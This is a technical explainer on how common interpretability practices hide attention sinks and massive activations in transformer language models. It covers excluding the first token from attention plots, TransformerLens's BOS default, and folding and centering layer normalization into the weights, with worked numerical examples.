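# Interpretability tool conventions that hide attention sinks and massive activations

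## Background: attention, normalization and the first token

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of the networks it studies today are transformer language models, the kind behind chatbots, which take in a text and output a probability for every possible next word. In nearly all of these models, much of the attention goes to the first position of the text, which often holds only a marker without meaning, and a few internal values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Such large values can dominate a plot or an average, and interpretability researchers routinely make choices that hide them. How a transformer computes determines what each choice preserves and removes.

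### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Its layers then add to these vectors. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, a term central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A number that an early layer adds therefore stays until a later layer adds its opposite.

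Layers come in two kinds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions. Its many attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 attention layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in all.

A head at position $i$ first computes a score for each position $j$ that it can draw on. It multiplies the vector at $i$ by one learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, multiplies the vector at $j$ by another to get a key $k_j$, and takes their dot product, divided by the square root of the head's width: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

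$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

A third matrix turns each vector $x_j$ into a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head averages the value vectors by their weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The weights settle where information comes from, and the value vectors settle what arrives.

Both sums stop at $i$ because these models use a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position (position 0) is therefore the only one that every position can attend to. It can attend only to itself, so its residual stream depends only on the first token. Many models and tools start every text with the same special token, called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which makes the vectors at the first position the same in every text.

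### When a head has nothing to match

Softmax makes a head's attention weights at each position positive and sum to one, so the head cannot give every token zero weight. Many heads respond to something specific that is absent at most positions in most texts, but they must still distribute their full attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for why surplus attention collects on uninformative tokens. It usually collects on the first token, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) attributes to the causal mask, because only the first token is visible from every position.

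Suppose a head can attend to eleven tokens, and the first has a score of 6 while the other ten have a score of 0. The exponential of 6 is about 403 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the total is about 413. The first token receives 403/413 of the attention, or about 0.976, and each of the others receives about 0.0024. The head's output therefore depends mostly on the first token's value vector. If that vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the weighted sum has a length of at most about 0.12. With eleven equal scores, the same bound would be 0.92. The head thus puts nearly all its attention on one token and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which is called no-op attention.

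If one of the ordinary tokens scores 10 instead of 0, its exponential is about 22,026, its weight rises to 0.98, and the first token's weight falls below 0.02. The head then passes on that token's value vector at nearly full size. A large fixed score on the first token therefore acts as a threshold that another token's score must exceed before the head has much effect.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's open model Gemma 7B. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the BOS token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. One head is only an illustration, and there are other accounts of what attention to the BOS token is for. Barbero and colleagues themselves argue that it keeps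 the representations of different tokens from blending too much.

### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

The vectors that enter an attention or MLP layer are not quite the residual stream itself. In most current models each layer first rescales the stream, computes on the rescaled copy, and adds its output back to the original. The rescaling step is layer normalization, which takes its name from *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) is, coordinate by coordinate:

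$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean, on the hypothesis that it was dispensable:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

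RMSNorm performed comparably in their tests and cut running time by between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. The Llama models use it.

The denominator is the normalization scale. It differs from token to token, and a single large coordinate can determine it. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, each of size 0.2. Its root mean square is 0.2, so RMSNorm (ignoring the gain) scales every coordinate to size 1. If one coordinate is changed to 2,600, the root mean square rises to about 40.6. RMSNorm then scales the large coordinate to 64, which is the square root of 4,096 and the maximum it can return for a vector of this length. It scales the others to about 0.005. The next layer receives a vector that points almost exactly along one axis, and the other 4,095 coordinates are about 200 times smaller than they would be without the large one.

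The gain is the same for every token, so it can be folded, meaning multiplied into the weight matrix that follows. Folding removes one set of parameters without changing the model's outputs. The normalization scale cannot be folded in the same way because it varies from token to token.

### Sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions

Three phenomena involve unusually high numbers, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

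An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention weight regardless of the text. Su and colleagues add that a sink must also contribute little relative to the attention it receives, because an informative token can receive high attention too. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 prompts through the Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 78.29% of heads in the 405B model and 45.97% in the 8B model. The paper's introduction describes the larger figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads.

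An attention sink can form without a BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters with and without one, and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 0.3 of its attention on average. Models trained without a BOS token still formed a sink at the first position in about 65% of heads. A model trained with the BOS token always at the first position had sinks in 90.84% of heads. When the token was removed at test time, that figure fell to 0.05%, and the model's loss (average prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Whether a model's sink needs the BOS token or only the first position therefore depends on how the model was trained. The sink can also form at other positions, since McClendon and colleagues found that its location can change with the random seed used for training.

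A massive activation is an unusually large value at one coordinate of one token's residual stream vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and required a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the surrounding values. In LLaMA2-7B, it found at most four such values among about 40,000 in a short sentence, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and all at the first token or at the first full stop or line break. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the same criterion to 24 recent open models, and 20 met it. Qwen3-8B peaked at 17,664, where the median in the same token's vector was 3.14. Peak size varies widely between model families. The four Qwen3.5 models peaked between 122 and 956 in the layers chosen for comparison, while the largest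 Gemma 3 model reached 696,320.

An outlier dimension is one coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large at most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They ranked all values in the layer by size and called a coordinate an outlier if its median over 50,000 text fragments fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. In Pythia-12b, setting the 36 outliers to zero cut the accuracy of next-word prediction from 43.0% to 34.3% and made the model predict common words less often. They found no massive activations in that layer, using a criterion they borrowed for the comparison.

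Massive activations and outlier dimensions are defined differently, but one coordinate can satisfy both definitions. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried a massive activation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), who call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report an overlap in Qwen3-235B, where coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large at most other tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses "massive activations" more loosely, for large values present at every token, which would count as outlier dimensions under the definitions here.

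Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same token, but they can be separated, so a method that hides one does not automatically hide the other. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalization. One change in normalization reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while the share of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the pairing is also weaker in models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute.

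### Circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, such as a few dozen attention heads, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They judge the claim partly by the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they disable the rest of the model.

Ablation means disabling a component of a model. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the output on some other input. The choice of method can change the result. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same activations to their averages instead, accuracy was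 68.94%. Together, these results show that the model needs large values there but does not need them to vary with the text.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is called a latent. Researchers hope that many latents will correspond to something a person can name.

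### The five conventions

Five conventions in using these tools affect what researchers see of the first token and the large activations. Researchers often leave the first token out of attention plots to make the weights among the remaining tokens easier to see. They commonly fold layer normalization into the neighbouring matrices before analysing a model's weights. To test a proposed circuit, they use mean ablation, which replaces the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages. When training sparse autoencoders, researchers often drop the first token's activations from the training data, and many also rescale the activations to a standard size beforehand.

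## 2019 to 2022: attention plots that leave out the first token

Leaving a heavily attended token out of an analysis goes back at least to studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other, and it learned mainly by filling in blanked-out words. Each input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage of text, and neither token stands for a word.

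### The separator token in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT-base, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, including two separators. The separators received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to the classification token, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas.

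Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a no-op, used when a head's function does not apply. For example, head 10 in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. It picks the right word for 86.8% of objects, against 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. In this head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects information about the whole passage, which other heads then read. In that case, heads at the separator's own position should attend broadly over the passage, but Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators.

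To test the idea, they computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, its gradients become very small. This supports the no-op account, but only in part. In the notation used above, the gradient for the weight $A_{ij}$ is

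$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} \cdot W_O v_j$$

The gradient is small when the token's value vector is short, or when the vector points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. But the calculation changes one attention weight and holds the others fixed, whereas softmax raises the other weights whenever one falls. The test therefore shows that what the head copies from the separator matters little, but it does not measure how much the model depends on the separator to keep attention away from other words.

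When Clark and colleagues scored attention heads on grammar, they ignored the two special tokens and took the remaining word that received the most attention as each head's prediction. They reported that ignoring these tokens did not significantly change accuracy for most heads. They also left out attention to the separator, for clarity, in a plot of head 6 in layer 9, which links prepositions to their objects.

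*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, notes that many attention studies excluded special tokens, and it objects to the practice. If attention to these tokens matters when the model runs, attention between words is not enough to draw conclusions from. The classification token may also store information about the whole sentence, in which case attention between words would not capture part of the sentence's structure.

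### Null attention in GPT-2

In GPT-2, which has a causal mask, the first token has the role that the separator has in BERT. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) computed attention statistics for the smallest version, which also has 144 heads, on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure was over 97%. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured a similar share, 52%, in GPT-2 Medium on a set of web pages.

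Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it as uninformative, because tokens seemed to attend to the first position by default when the sentence offered nothing relevant. Excluding it was reasonable given what they wanted to measure. They calculated the share of a head's attention that goes to each part of speech, and with the first token included, more than half of all attention would have counted towards the first word's part of speech. They also calculated the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, which would largely have measured each word's distance from the start.

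The excluded attention still affected one of Vig and Belinkov's results, the share of a head's attention that comes *from* each part of speech. The weights at each position sum to one, so with nothing excluded this share would equal the part of speech's frequency in the text, whatever the head did. With the first token excluded, a position counts only for the attention it gives to other tokens, so the share is higher for parts of speech where the head puts less null attention on the first token. Vig and Belinkov found nearly uniform shares in the first layers, which they attributed to heads there giving the first token little attention. In later layers, for 7 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head had more than double the average share. Such a head attends to the first token less than usual when it processes, for example, punctuation.

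The paper excluded the first token only from its statistics. Its plots of single sentences kept the token, and its overview of many heads shows a recognisable triangle for each head that attends to it. The paper doesn't mention a BOS token, so the excluded position apparently held the sentence's own first word, and the statistics left out any real grammatical links to that word along with the null attention.

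### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Excluding a token assumes that the attention it receives has little effect on the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in BERT, using the length of the vector a token contributes to the output, $A_{ij} W_O v_j$, instead of the attention weight alone. The paper used 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had released.

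Special tokens and punctuation again had large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $W_O v_j$ was −0.69, so occurrences that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These short vectors explain how a head can attend heavily to a token and copy almost nothing from it, which the gradient test had not explained.

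The measure also showed that BERT gives common words short vectors, an effect unrelated to special tokens. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. An attention plot therefore cannot show that the model discounts common words, even if it displays every token.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model, used its attention to work out which German word each English word came from, and compared the results with human alignments. In the best layer, attention weights gave an error rate of 29.8% and the weighted vectors 25.0%, averaged over five training runs. Part of the improvement came from the token that marks the end of the German sentence. This token often received heavy attention but had a short vector, so the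 method suppressed it without a rule to exclude it.

Neither model works like GPT-2, so these numbers do not establish that the first token in GPT-2 contributes little. The short BOS vector in the Gemma 7B head described earlier fits the same pattern. The measure remains in use. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an attention viewer from Anthropic that uses the length of the contribution to choose which pairs of tokens to analyse in detail, but its main display still colours tokens by attention weight.

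### Hiding, rescaling and omitting

An attention plot is usually a grid with a row for each attending token and a column for each token that receives attention. "Leaving out the first token" can mean three things.

If a researcher hides the first column without rescaling the other weights, the visible weights in each row sum to less than one, and a row in which the head is idle looks nearly blank. The reader can still infer the missing attention from the remaining weights, unless the plotting software sets its darkest colour to the largest value still shown.

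A researcher can also hide the column and rescale each row so that it sums to one again. This discards the information about how much attention the first token received. In the background example, a head gave the first of eleven tokens a weight of 0.976 and the other ten about 0.0024 each. Rescaling divides those ten weights by their sum, 0.024, and each becomes 0.1. Now take a head that really does average over the ten tokens, with a weight of 0.098 on each and 0.02 on the first. After rescaling, its weights are also 0.1. If the first value vector again has length 0.1 and the others length 1, the outputs of the two heads differ greatly:

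| Head | Weight on the first token | Weight on each other token | Same weight after rescaling | Maximum length of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.976 | 0.0024 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Averaging | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

Rescaling distorts only the rows where the head is idle. When one of the ten tokens had a score of 10, its weight was 0.98, and rescaling raises that to just under 1.

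Vig and Belinkov rescaled the remaining weights only when computing entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For the idle row above, rescaling raises entropy from 0.17 to 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens. To avoid this problem, they excluded every position that gave the first token more than 90% of its attention. That rule removes the idle row, but it keeps a position that gives the first token 89%, and rescaling multiplies that position's other weights by about nine.

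The same operation is available in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) contains a function that scores how well a head fits a known type, such as heads that attend to the previous token. The score is normally the share of the head's attention that fits the type. An option, off by default, sets the BOS column to zero and divides by the remaining attention. Suppose a head gives BOS 0.97 of its attention at every position, the previous token 0.02 and everything else 0.01. It scores 0.02 without the option and 0.67 with it. The second score correctly reflects how the head distributes its remaining attention, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the head is active at most positions.

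The third practice is to omit the BOS token. This changes the model's input and therefore its computation, whereas hiding and rescaling change only what the researcher sees. The first real word moves to position 0, where it is likely to become the attention sink. If the researcher also hides the first column, the plot loses a word of the text instead of only the BOS token, as apparently happened with the Wikipedia sentences.

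Hiding the column makes the rest of the pattern easier to read. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a column of weights near 0.9 dominates the plot, and differences between weights of 0.01 and 0.05 are almost invisible, even though they can indicate what the head responds to. Vig and Belinkov found a head in layer 5 that concentrates on words in repeated phrases, often far apart. They could describe it by its average distance of 14.2 tokens only because they had excluded null attention.

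That argument holds for which word a head selects when it selects one, but it is weaker for how often the head is active and why, because the first token's score sets the threshold that other words must exceed. A plot without the first token's column doesn't show this threshold, so a description of the head based on the plot can miss it. The risk is greatest when the rows are rescaled, because rescaling also removes the faintness that would have hinted at an idle head.

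### A resting position by default

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and it became a common tool for circuit research. By default, the library puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before each input text, even for models trained without one, such as GPT-2. GPT-2 has no separate BOS token, so the library uses its end-of-text token instead.

Nanda explains why TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. Attention weights must sum to one, so heads that would otherwise be "off" normally attend to the first token. This makes little difference in training, where inputs run to more than 1,000 tokens, but it can matter a great deal in the short prompts researchers like to study. A BOS token gives these heads somewhere else to attend, so the information in the first real word isn't lost. Nanda calls the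 default "a bit of a hack" and reports changing position on it more than once, but found that it seemed to make GPT-2 easier to interpret.

The notebook's example is a sentence in which Claire and Mary go to the shops and Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 should continue with "Claire". With the BOS token, the model's score for "Claire" exceeds its score for "Mary" by 6.754, which corresponds to odds of about 860 to 1. Without it, the gap is 2.782, or about 16 to 1. This is a single prompt, and an awkward one because "Claire" splits into two tokens when it opens a text. The split occurs in both versions, so it cannot explain the drop alone. Without BOS, however, the first half of the name also occupies the position that idle heads attend to.

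The default was still in place in 2026. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, the library's tool for preparing datasets joins documents, cuts them into rows of equal length and also starts each row with BOS by default, so the token can precede text from the middle of a document. A separate function removes the token, and many researchers who train sparse autoencoders drop that position.

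Penzai, another library for inspecting and editing neural networks, has a tool called *KnockOutAttentionHeads* that disables a head by redirecting all of its attention to the BOS token, on the assumption that this is a reasonable default for many heads. The documentation warns that the method may work less well for heads that never attend to BOS.

The people who built these tools therefore knew about the attention to the first token and had a plausible explanation for it. They worked around it so that research on other behaviour could proceed, much as Vig and Belinkov had done. Researchers writing circuit papers then decided for themselves whether to mention it when describing a head.

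### An induction circuit at position 0

A small test of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, shows how badly a circuit can fail when a meaningful token occupies the first position. If token A is followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction circuit makes B more likely to come next. The simplest version needs two heads. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, which adds information about A to the residual stream at B's position. A head in the second layer attends from the later A to the position with this information and copies the token there, B.

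The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines such a circuit in a small model available in TransformerLens, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. When the prompt began with BOS and the pair was at positions 1 and 2, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after the second A. Without BOS, the first A was at position 0 and the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower. The second-layer head's attention pattern changed accordingly.

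When the author ran the model on position information alone, the first-layer head failed to attend from position 1 to position 0. That could explain the result, but the author notes that the cause could also be what the first-layer head copies, or the second-layer head's queries and keys.

A simpler explanation is that Nanda trained these small models with a BOS token at the start of every text. He warns in the notebook that they will probably break without one, and the blog's author also considers this the likely cause. The test removed the BOS token and moved A to position 0 at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. A run with an unrelated token in place of BOS at position 0, and the pair starting at position 1, would separate them. GPT-2 did not learn to rely on a BOS token in this way, so the size of this failure is a poor guide to what happens in GPT-2.

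## 2021 to 2022: layer normalization folded into the weights

An attention plot shows what one head does on one text, so circuit researchers study the weights to find results that hold on every text. If one layer writes to the residual stream with a matrix $W_A$ and a later layer reads from it with $W_B$, the product $W_B W_A$ describes the direct connection between them. But layer normalization comes between the two matrices, and its scale depends on everything else in the residual stream, so the product isn't exact.

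### Setting layer normalization aside

Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalization in the main text of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, although the models they analysed had it. They count this among their more superficial simplifications, unlike the removal of MLP layers, which they call dramatic. Including layer normalization explicitly would have complicated the formulas, and it can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scaling. They also expected that it could be replaced with batch normalization, which folds completely into the weights because its mean and variance are fixed after training.

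In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues explain how they handled layer normalization. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and the gain and bias are fixed, so only the division by the normalization scale depends nonlinearly on the text. This division multiplies a token's whole vector by one number, which can be moved to the front of any chain of matrix products. They therefore treat the scale as a token-dependent weight on each path through the model. They acknowledge that paths through different layers pass through different scales, which makes the paths hard to compare, and suggest training future models with batch normalization to avoid the problem.

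A less carefully worded note to the paper's main text describes layer normalization as a fixed transformation "up to a constant scalar". The scale is constant only within one token's vector at one layer, and it changes when a researcher intervenes on the model.

Setting layer normalization aside also supports the paper's claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. The gain breaks this symmetry because it multiplies each coordinate separately. Folding the gain into the weights restores the symmetry, since rotation does not change a vector's length. Elhage and colleagues conclude that studying individual coordinates of the residual stream doesn't really make sense. However, massive activations occur at particular coordinates, and a researcher who accepted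 the argument had little reason to look for them there.

### Folding the gain and the bias

TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, automated this algebra. By default, its standard loading function folds layer normalization into the weights, centers two sets of weights, and moves some biases.

To derive the folding step, write $\sigma$ for the normalization scale and $\hat{x}$ for the vector after centering and division, so that $\hat{x}_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sigma$. Layer normalization outputs $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$, where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The layer then applies a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$:

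$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W \, \text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

The right-hand side is again a matrix applied to a vector, plus a bias. The new matrix is $W$ with each column $j$ multiplied by $\gamma_j$, and the new bias is $W\beta + b$. The library makes this change to the query, key and value matrices, the input matrices of the MLP layers and the unembedding matrix, which turns the last residual stream vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It folds in $\beta$ before $\gamma$ because the new bias depends on the original $W$.

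Nanda argues that it never makes sense to think of the gain and the next matrix separately. A weight of 5 on a coordinate with a gain of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on a coordinate with a gain of 1, but the first looks ten times more important in a plot of the unfolded weights.

Folding also prevents an error in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a head raises a token's logit. The method takes the dot product of the head's output and the token's row of the unembedding matrix. According to TransformerLens, the result is misleading and may be incorrect without folding, because the gain is part of the map from the residual stream to the logits.

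### Centering the weights

After layer normalization subtracts the mean, the coordinates of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry in a row of the next matrix does not change the result. For each row, the library adds the constant that makes the entries average zero.

It does something similar to the weights that write to the residual stream. Every layer subtracts the mean before it reads, so no layer ever uses the mean. Let $P$ be the operation that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its coordinates. If a layer adds the output $o$ to the stream $x$, then

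$$P(x + o) = P(x + Po)$$

Replacing $o$ with $Po$ doesn't change the vector that any later layer reads. The scale also stays the same, because layer normalization computes it after subtracting the mean. The library centers the token and position embeddings, as well as the output weights and biases of the attention and MLP layers.

Centering works only if everything that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean. Because of a bug in Nanda's training code, some models he trained have RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, before the unembedding. The TransformerLens code shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* does not center the weights that write to the stream in these models.

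Centering changes the raw residual stream. In a vector of 768 coordinates, a single value of 3,000 adds about 3.9 to the mean. Centering lowers the large value only slightly, to about 2,996, but it also lowers each of the other 767 coordinates by 3.9, which may be more than their original size. Layer normalization would have subtracted the same amount before the next layer, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But a researcher who compares raw activations from the original and processed models will find different values at the first position.

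The third centering step applies to the unembedding. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, and subtracting a constant $c$ from every logit makes no difference:

$$\frac{e^{z_k - c}}{\sum_m e^{z_m - c}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

The library chooses $c$ so that the logits average zero. This changes the logits but not the differences between them, so the output probabilities stay the same. Components that add the same amount to every logit then no longer look important. The library turns this step off for models that pass their logits through a smooth cap before softmax, because it would change their output probabilities.

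### Moving the value biases

In some models, each value vector includes a bias $b_V$ that is the same for every token. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, the bias passes through the weighted average unchanged:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_V \hat{x}_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V \hat{x}_j + b_V$$

The library sets $b_V$ to zero and adds $W_O b_V$ for each head to the output bias of the whole layer. This preserves the layer's output exactly, but it can change which heads appear to be idle. If $W_V \hat{x}$ at the first token is close to $-b_V$, the first token's value vector in the original model is close to zero, and a head that attends only to that token adds almost nothing. In the processed model, the value vector is close to $-b_V$, so the head appears to write a constant vector, which the layer's output bias cancels.

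This affects any measure based on the length of value vectors, including the one Kobayashi and colleagues introduced. It also affects zero ablation, since setting a head's output to zero no longer removes the part the library has moved to the layer's bias. Models without value biases can be affected as well, because the library creates biases for them to absorb the bias from layer normalization, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

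### Which steps work for RMSNorm

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and has no bias, so only some of the steps apply to it.

| Step | Valid with layer normalization | Valid with RMSNorm | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the gain | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fold the bias | Yes | No bias to fold | None |
| Center the weights that read the stream | Yes | No | None where valid |
| Center the weights that write to the stream | Yes | No | None where valid |
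| Center the unembedding across tokens | Yes | Yes | Logits shift, probabilities stay the same |
| Move the value biases | Yes | Yes | None |

For RMSNorm models, TransformerLens applies only the processing steps that are valid and prints a warning that it is skipping the centering of the writing weights. It doesn't fold the weights of OLMo 2, which normalizes each layer's output instead of its input, or of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP weights. For models in reduced numerical precision, it recommends loading the weights without processing, because the steps are algebraically exact but the new weights round differently from the old ones.

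Within these limits, folding and centering remove nothing that the model uses. Both remained the default until 2026, when TransformerLens 3 made them optional for models loaded in the new way.

### What normalized activations look like after folding

Folding does change the activations a researcher records at a layer's input. Take the vectors (100, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 2). RMSNorm divides the first by about 50 and the second by about 1.8. Suppose the gain is 0.1 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others, and the next layer sums all four coordinates.

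| | (100, 2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization scale | 50.0 | 1.80 |
| Reading with the gain folded | (2.0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.55, 1.11, 1.11, 1.11) |
| Reading without folding | (0.20, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.055, 1.11, 1.11, 1.11) |
| Sum in the next layer | 0.32 | 3.38 |

The sum is the same with and without folding, because folding multiplies the next layer's first weight by 0.1. Either way, the large value makes the other three coordinates about 28 times smaller. But folding makes the large value easier to see in this example, because the large coordinate is 50 times the size of its neighbours with folding and only 5 times their size without it.

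The example also shows why centering is wrong for an RMSNorm model. Subtracting the mean of 26.5 from the first vector before normalizing it gives about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The three ordinary coordinates change sign and become more than ten times larger in magnitude.

Real gains can be far smaller than 0.1. Qiu and colleagues found that in models that use RMSNorm before each layer, the gain on outlier dimensions was often tiny. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains were close to 1, but the gain for one outlier dimension, coordinate 304, was as low as 0.004. With that gain, the first coordinate in the example would be 0.008 without folding, a fifth of the size of its neighbours. A researcher who recorded the layer's input in the original model could miss the outlier, while folding would reveal it. Folding moves the small factor into the next weight matrix, so a fair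 estimate of the coordinate's contribution requires multiplying the activation by the weight.

TransformerLens makes the difference harder to notice. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/rms_norm.py* (2026), the library records normalized activations before applying the gain, so they give the folded reading whether or not the user has folded the weights. The code for ordinary layer normalization, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026), follows the same order, although a comment describes the recording point as the output. Recording the output of the whole normalization step instead gives the unfolded reading.

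### The gain as an amplifier in BERT

Engineers moved the same gain out of layer normalization for a different purpose, quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Because 6 bits give only 64 levels to cover the whole range of values, a single extreme value leaves few levels for the others. In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of the extreme values in BERT and similar models.

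Wei and colleagues found that the gain made outliers larger, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues later found in newer models. In a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the gain and the output of layer normalization both had extreme values at the same coordinates, such as 308. The outliers were weaker without the gain, so Wei and colleagues moved it into the weights of the next layer, using the same identity as TransformerLens. BERT normalizes the residual stream itself, after each layer has added its output, so they also had to apply the gain on the shortcut that carries the stream past the next layer. They kept the bias in the normalization step as $\beta/\gamma$.

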